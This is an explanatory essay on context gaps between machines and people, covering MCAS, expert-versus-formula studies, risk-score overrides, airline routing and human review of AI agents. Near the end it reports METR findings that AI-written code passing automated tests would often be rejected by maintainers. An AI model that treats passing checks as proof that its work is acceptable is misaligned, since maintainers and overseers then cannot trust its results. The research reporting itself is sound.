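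A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta by hand. People could therefore stop the machine without knowing what was wrong with it. But the crew's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know that switching off the trim had worked.

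After the first crash, Boeing told pilots to switch off the electric trim and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Lion Air crew's main problem was poor observability, since they could not see what was moving the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew knew much more but could not direct the machine, because turning MCAS off also removed the powered trim they needed to undo what it had done.

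Boeing designed MCAS badly, and ordinary engineering would have prevented the crashes. The redesigned software compares both sensors, stays inactive if they disagree too much, and acts only once for each high reading. But the general problem remains, because engineers add a second sensor when they have considered that the first could be wrong, and Boeing's designers had dismissed that possibility.

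Other accidents suggest that the crews' difficulties were not limited to MCAS. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Crews often could not tell from the available signs which system was misbehaving, and a flood of alerts could hide the important one. One automated system could also compensate for another's fault, concealing it until the aircraft was harder to recover. The researchers selected cases in which automation caused trouble, so the study does not show how often crews resolve a mismatch without incident.

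### Can a machine notice that its model is wrong?

The redesigned MCAS can detect a mismatch that the original could not, so the claim that a machine cannot detect one is too broad. A machine has no basis for responding differently to two situations that give it exactly the same inputs. A single sensor can give the same reading when the angle is high and when the sensor is wrong, and a person who saw only that reading could not tell the difference either. A second sensor can separate the two cases, but not if both sensors freeze at the same wrong angle.

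*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that neural networks cannot detect when someone is using them outside the context they were trained for, and cannot warn the user. The column's reasoning is that a network's internal rules are fixed after training, and retraining is too slow to help in the moment. This overstates the limits of current systems. A technician can tell a language model that a valve is closed, and the model can change its diagnosis in the same conversation without retraining.

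Machines also have at least three ways of noticing trouble without a person telling them first.

**Estimating uncertainty.** Suppose the pump program reports 99% confidence in every diagnosis. Its model fits 95% of cases, and in those it is right 99% of the time. In the other 5%, such as when a valve is closed, it is right only 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95%. Engineers can use past records to correct the reported confidence to 95%, which is accurate on average. But the program still reports the same confidence for every case, so the technician doesn't know which diagnoses to doubt. To help the technician, the estimate has to fall when the model does not fit, which is possible only if the inputs contain some sign of the misfit.

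**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** A program can compare each new reading with its training data and raise an alarm if the reading is very different. This would catch a broken sensor that reported an impossible temperature. The closed valve is harder to detect because the training data already contains many low-pressure readings from worn pumps. The alarm can also go off for readings that are unusual but harmless.

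A program that asked whether anyone was working on the pipes would have learned about the valve. Current language models can ask such questions, though not equally well. In the teammate test by Wu, Pappu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was far better than Grok 4.7 at drawing out a fact that a teammate did not know was important.

That test favours asking, because a teammate always had the answer. At work, a question helps only if something prompts the machine to ask it and somebody knows the answer. Asking also takes time and attention. The 737 MAX pilots could not have told the software whether its sensor was right while they were struggling to keep the nose up. The RealCLI test could not show whether agents ask about things that nobody thought to write down, because its simulated user had no such information to give.

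The last two steps of the argument therefore hold in a weaker form. When a mismatch leaves no trace in a machine's inputs, only something with other information can find it, such as a person, another sensor or a second program. People have an advantage because they can go and look for evidence that no designer thought to collect, for example by following the pipe back to the valve. Whether this improves the pair's results depends on how often people know something relevant and act on it correctly.

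### Related ideas

A context gap can make a system brittle, meaning that it fails sharply on unforeseen cases. The pilots' planner that treated forecasts as certain had both problems. The bearing model has a context gap but is not especially brittle, because ignoring the damp storeroom costs the factory $400 a year and breaks nothing. A program can also be brittle when its model is accurate. For example, it may describe every part correctly but crash when a parts list exceeds 1,000 lines.

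Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the cases a machine was trained on and those it is used on. If a fault detector was trained on pumps moving clean water, switching the factory to slurry causes such a shift. The context gap can exist without any shift. If nobody has ever recorded valve positions, the detector will confuse closed valves with worn pumps from its first day, at the same rate as in its training data.

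The frame problem began in logic-based AI as the problem of how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. A program that plans to move a spare pump from the store to the production line needs to conclude that the pump will still be blue and that the other pumps will still be running. The column on the context problem uses the term more loosely, for AI's tendency to make mistakes in new situations. This looser meaning is closer to the context gap, which also affects machines that do no logical planning, such as MCAS.

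Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words, is one source of the gap and perhaps the hardest to remove. An experienced technician, for example, may hear that a bearing is failing without being able to describe the sound. But much of the context a machine lacks is easy to state. Someone could easily have told the pump program about the plumbers, and the developer in the METR trial could explain why an odd line of code had to stay. Designers who treat all missing context as tacit may overlook facts they could collect with a form or a question.

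### People also work from partial models

Smith applied his argument to people as well as machines. He thought we should be uneasy about any plan that gives a computer or a person only seconds to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because either would be reasoning from a partial model with no time to check it. He suggested looking for ways to slow the weapons down.

He also mentioned an incident in which an operator created the false situation by mistakenly loading a training tape, which simulated a full-scale Soviet attack, onto a computer in the American warning system. By chance, that computer took over when the main one developed a problem, and for some tense moments the simulation passed for a real attack. The officials in the Thule case also relied on a model, in which the Soviet Union would not attack while its leader was in New York. The inference was sensible, but it would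 have misled them if Moscow had planned an attack around it.

Woods's diagram of a joint system shows that mismatches can arise between the machine's model, the changing world, and the person's model of both. All of these mismatches occurred on the Lion Air flight. The software was using a false angle of attack, the pilots' model of the aircraft did not include MCAS, and the warnings they heard confused them about how it was flying. Boeing's designers also had an incomplete model of the pilots, because they expected crews to recognise the fault quickly as a familiar type of stabiliser problem.

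The machine can also take more into account than the person does. The column gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, partly with a move that human players considered absurd. In the factory, a program that measures vibration every second may have recorded a bearing getting steadily worse over two weeks. The technician, standing beside a pump that sounds normal, might dismiss the program's warning and blame the plumbers again. To avoid this mistake, the technician needs to see the two weeks of readings, just as the program needs information about the valve.

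## When people's wider knowledge improves the result

The technician who walked past the plumbers had information that the pump program lacked, and acting on it would have saved the pump. But researchers have compared expert judgment with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have mostly done better. Seeing more than a machine's model covers therefore doesn't mean that people will usually improve on its results.

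### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, brought together the early comparisons of two methods of prediction in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Both methods start from facts about a person, such as a patient's history and test scores. In clinical prediction, an expert forms a judgment from the facts. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them, so the same facts always produce the same answer. The facts can be of any kind, so a formula can use a nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn as well as a blood pressure reading.

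Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a correction to one study that Meehl had first scored for the experts. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of new students. The equation used only the student's high school record and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both, plus further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and a personal interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

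Grove and Meehl also summarised a much larger collection of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, from medical diagnoses to parole violations. They counted a method as better only if its lead was at least about as large as the gap between 60% and 50% accuracy. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The eight had no obvious feature in common, so they give no evidence of a particular field in which experts excel. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

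These results are strong evidence against the assumption that wider knowledge helps. In most of the studies, the expert had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had information the expert lacked. Training and experience made little difference.

But the studies do not show that the experts' extra information was worthless. A counsellor may learn something useful in an interview but give it too much weight, or weigh it differently from one student to the next. The studies also compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, so they do not show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and changes it only in selected cases.

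### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for such cases. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is certain, strongly affects the outcome, and is not something the formula uses. Meehl thought that clinicians rarely have facts as clear as this.

Their rarity matters because people also override formulas for weaker reasons. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and in 20 of them an expert correctly spots a broken leg and reverses a wrong answer, adding 20 right answers. The expert also reverses other predictions on hunches that are no better than chance, in cases where the formula is right 80% of the time. Each of these reversals replaces an 80% chance of being right with a 20% chance, losing 0.6 right answers on average. After 34 of them, the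 expert has, on average, lost more right answers than the 20 broken legs added.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines how managers overrode a hiring test at 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiting managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred after reading résumés and holding interviews. Half of the workers left within 99 days, so the study mainly measured how long people stayed.

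With the test in place, firms hired workers who stayed about 25% longer than the researchers would otherwise have expected. But managers often hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. For each hire, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired. They divided the total by the highest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies to get the manager's exception rate. If a manager with three green and two yellow applicants hires one of each, the manager has chosen a yellow applicant over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 33%. The average across the firms was 22%.

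Workers stayed about 6% less time when their manager's rate of exceptions to the test was one standard deviation higher, even after adjusting for location and the mix of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. It increased how long people stayed by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

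Hoffman and colleagues could not see who had received a job offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look as if they had overruled the test. The pattern persisted when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. They also looked at green and yellow applicants whom managers had passed over for a red one but hired in a later month. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. The researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in people who worked faster, although they had output data for only a quarter of the workers.

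The managers differed in ways that nobody controlled, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment. It also concerns averages, and some managers may have had good reasons for their exceptions. The managers had few chances to improve because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues expect private judgment to be worth more in skilled jobs with complicated tasks.

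### Call workers and a faulty risk score

The hiring test was working properly when managers overruled it, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines people using software that had developed a fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, the software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

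Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software sometimes calculated the score from false inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores with correct data and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on their screens:

- When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others.
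- Workers sent 66% of the cases that the software marked as highest risk for investigation. The share was 57% for those that it had marked by mistake.

Social workers who then visited the families reached similar conclusions. Among investigations with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they opened a case in more than half of those the software had scored too low, but in only 15% of the rest.

The workers took some account of the software. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the cases chosen shifted towards those with high scores. The share of investigations that led to services, or to a link with a case already open for the family, rose from 37% to 44%. This compares two periods, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

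This is good evidence that people can correct a machine in real work, but it has limits. The errors in the scores were often small, the workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than too high, and they still sent more than half of the wrongly marked cases for investigation. Their advantage also came partly from having more accurate versions of the machine's information. They could hear the caller and look up the correct records, which let them work like a second sensor on an aircraft. Hiding the records to save time would have removed much of this protection.

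De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. People who start the job with a score on the screen may not become as good at reading the records. Bainbridge had the same concern about the second generation of plant operators.

### Testing whether a person's judgment adds information

Experts can know something important that a machine doesn't and still do worse overall, so an organisation that only compares their accuracy may miss that knowledge. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a direct test for it. The test finds pairs of cases that look identical to the machine, swaps the expert's judgments within some of the pairs, and checks whether the judgments become less accurate.

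Suppose two pumps have the same pressure, temperature and vibration readings. A technician correctly judges that pump A is sound and pump B is worn, so swapping the two judgments would make both wrong. If the technician had used only those readings, any difference between the judgments would be unrelated to the difference between the pumps, and a swap would be as likely to help as to harm.

One pair proves little, but suppose there are 12 pairs in which the technician judged the two pumps differently and only one pump was worn. The technician correctly identified the worn pump in 10 of them. Someone who knew only the readings would do at least that well about 2% of the time, the same as the chance of getting 10 or more heads in 12 coin tosses. The technician therefore probably knows something that no program could learn from those three readings.

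Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to estimate who needs hospital care. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time, judged by what later happened to the patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have missed almost as few serious cases. On accuracy alone, the hospitals could have replaced the physicians' decisions with the score.

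The researchers then matched 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The physicians had evidently learned something from the patients that the score did not include. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

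The result depends on which facts the machine has. A hospital that added blood thinner use to the formula would have to run the test again, and the physicians might then add less. The test also works badly if the expert's decision changes the outcome. Alur and colleagues thought this was a smaller problem here because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

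Once an organisation knows that its experts can improve an algorithm's predictions, it needs to find out in which cases. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that a set of algorithms cannot tell apart, then use the expert's judgment to make predictions within each group. They tried this on 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But among the 148 patients (nearly 30%) for whom all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung, the radiologists could identify some who did not have one.

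Replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would have achieved almost nothing. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the algorithms were right about 106. Two of the radiologists were right about 107 and the other about 97. The radiologists' answers could still help a hospital decide who needs another scan. Only 28% of the group had no collapse, but 51% of the 35 patients whom one radiologist cleared had none.

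The correct answers in this test were the majority view of five other radiologists, so the test may favour radiologists over algorithms. None of the three radiologists examined the patient, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently.

Both papers suggest an answer to Grove and Meehl's objection to experts who say they use both methods. When a formula and an expert disagree about an applicant, a college can't both admit and reject that person, but it can use the expert's opinion as another input to the formula and learn from past cases how much weight to give it. Grove and Meehl themselves accepted experts' ratings as inputs. This arrangement keeps the expert's knowledge but doesn't let the expert override the formula on a hunch. It works only where there are enough past cases, and it could have missed the fault in Allegheny County if the past cases had contained no such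 fault.

### Knowledge in one place and authority in another

A person's knowledge can improve a decision only if it reaches whoever makes that decision. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) describes a Boeing 727 flying from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and agreed with the captain on a new route along Florida's east coast. An air traffic controller then refused the route because of heavy traffic, and the crew went back to the original one.

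Nobody told the dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other flights and thought the problem was solved. By the time the captain called, the storms had closed Miami and lay between the aircraft and its other usable airports. The aircraft was low on fuel, and the crew had to fly through the line of storms in severe turbulence to land. The dispatcher had the best information about the weather, but the crew and the controller had the authority to change the route.

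Smith and colleagues found a similar mismatch in how airlines planned routes in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed the arrangement twice in the 1990s:

| Arrangement | Who decided the route | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | FAA traffic managers | They did not know the airlines' costs and priorities |
| From 1992 | FAA traffic managers, after airlines could ask for alternatives | Each request took staff time, and airlines found the managers too cautious |
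| From 1995 | Airline dispatchers, within limits | They did not know where traffic would build up |

Under the 1992 arrangement, one airline made 15,279 requests in a year. The FAA approved 75% of them, which saved an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel. The requests also led the airlines and the FAA to talk to each other, and airline staff gradually learned which routes would work at which times of day.

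The 1995 arrangement gave airlines more control but removed most of those conversations. Dispatchers planned shorter routes, but controllers then moved aircraft off them to avoid congestion. One dispatcher compared planning this way to "shooting ducks in the dark". Smith and colleagues examined 267 regular flights by one airline and found that 94 (35%) routinely burned more fuel than planned. About a fifth of those 94 lost more than the new route was supposed to save.

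Flights from Los Angeles to Dallas did worst. When traffic built up northwest of Dallas, the FAA sent some of them back to a southern route after take-off. For one morning departure, the airline expected its chosen route to save 3.5% of the fuel, but on days when the FAA moved the flight, it used 0.4% more fuel than the standard route would have. The prediction model may have caused some of the other shortfalls. The new arrangement still seems to have saved fuel overall.

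Giving everyone all the information would leave each person with too much to consider. A crew with a full weather display might also call the dispatcher less often and so lose the dispatcher's separate check. Smith and colleagues suggest deciding case by case whether to move the information, move the authority or prompt the right people to talk.

Obradovich and Smith (2002), in *Problem Solving in a Distributed Collaborative Environment*, observed such conversations in eight pairs, each with a dispatcher and an FAA traffic manager. One dispatcher wanted to avoid delays at Atlanta by sending some flights from Chicago to a different entry point for arriving aircraft. The traffic manager explained what other traffic would be crossing, landing and taking off there at that time, and the dispatcher realised that the change would gain nothing. This small, descriptive study shows what people can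 learn from each other, but it didn't measure how much fuel or time that saves.

A company that assigns a person to oversee an AI agent can make the same mistake as the FAA. The person with authority to approve a software change may know little about the system, while the engineer who knows why an old function must stay never sees the request.

### Does the advantage last as machines improve?

Chess is the best-known case of a person and a machine together beating the machine alone. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), by the former world champion Garry Kasparov, describes a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, which he attributed to the machines removing his advantage in calculation. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people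 and computers, teams of people with machines dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, and Kasparov attributed their success to a better process for using the machines.

By 2014 the lead had narrowed. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that year on a tournament in which mixed teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42. Chess programs have since become far stronger. On the usual rating scale, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. The best programs are rated around 3,600 and the best people around 2,850, so the person can expect about 0.013 points per game, or roughly one draw in 38 games. The ratings are only loosely comparable because people and programs rarely play each other, but a person who overrules such a program will nearly always make its move worse.

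Chess also suits machines unusually well because the rules contain everything relevant, the goal never changes, and no one has to judge whether a win is what a client wanted.

Paid work is less tidy. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real freelance projects to measure how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models.

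By the review formula, a person checking a machine that is right 41.3% of the time helps if they are at least 0.7 times as likely to fix a bad result as to spoil a good one, which almost anyone could manage. If agents reach 95%, the person will have to be 19 times as likely to fix a bad result as to spoil a good one. So the index shows that people have plenty of room to help today, and how quickly that room is shrinking. But it does not test agents on the whole job, because a client had already decided what was worth paying for and described it, and people judged the results.

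Software offers a direct test of whether those judgments matter. In a 2025 update on its work with open-source developers, METR reported giving 18 real tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38% of the agent's solutions passed the projects' automatic tests, but none was ready to be accepted as it stood. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected some human-written changes.

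The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to the maintainers' comments, so the exact share is a poor guide to current agents. Still, the tests in the study captured only part of what the maintainers wanted. Some of what the tests missed, such as a preferred style, is easy to write down for an agent, so part of the gap should close as projects document their standards.

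These cases can be read as evidence that the person is becoming a burden. Meehl's experts did no better than formulas despite having more information, chess players lost their advantage, and a reviewer must meet a higher standard each time the machine improves. People's knowledge can also be built into the machine. Once somebody adds blood thinners to the hospital's formula or connects the pump program to the plumbers' calendar, the physician or technician has one fewer reason to intervene. On this reading, a company should keep a person only while it can measure the benefit, and should expect to remove them.

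The other reading is that people are still useful, but at different points in the work. They would do less in the middle of a task and more at the start and end, choosing problems and judging whether the result fits. Clients still write the briefs for freelance work, and maintainers still decide what belongs in their projects. Smith's point about program verification supports this reading, since a proof cannot confirm that a specification describes the right thing. Someone still has to check that, which is especially hard for a program that decides who gets a loan.

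Choosing problems and judging results could also be automated. A model could learn from a project's past decisions to predict what its maintainers will accept, and could suggest problems worth working on. People are harder to replace where their own preferences partly determine whether the result is right. Even then, clients can approve work with faults they cannot see, and a person judging the output of many agents will lose attention as any other monitor does.

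The evidence favours the first reading for tasks with a fixed goal that a machine can check, such as chess, and the second for work whose goal a person knows but has not fully stated. Most jobs combine both kinds of goal. Where records exist, an organisation can repeat the swap test whenever it gives the machine a new source of information or replaces it with a better model. If the machine has all the relevant facts that the organisation's experts know, swapping their judgments between matching cases will no longer make the results worse.
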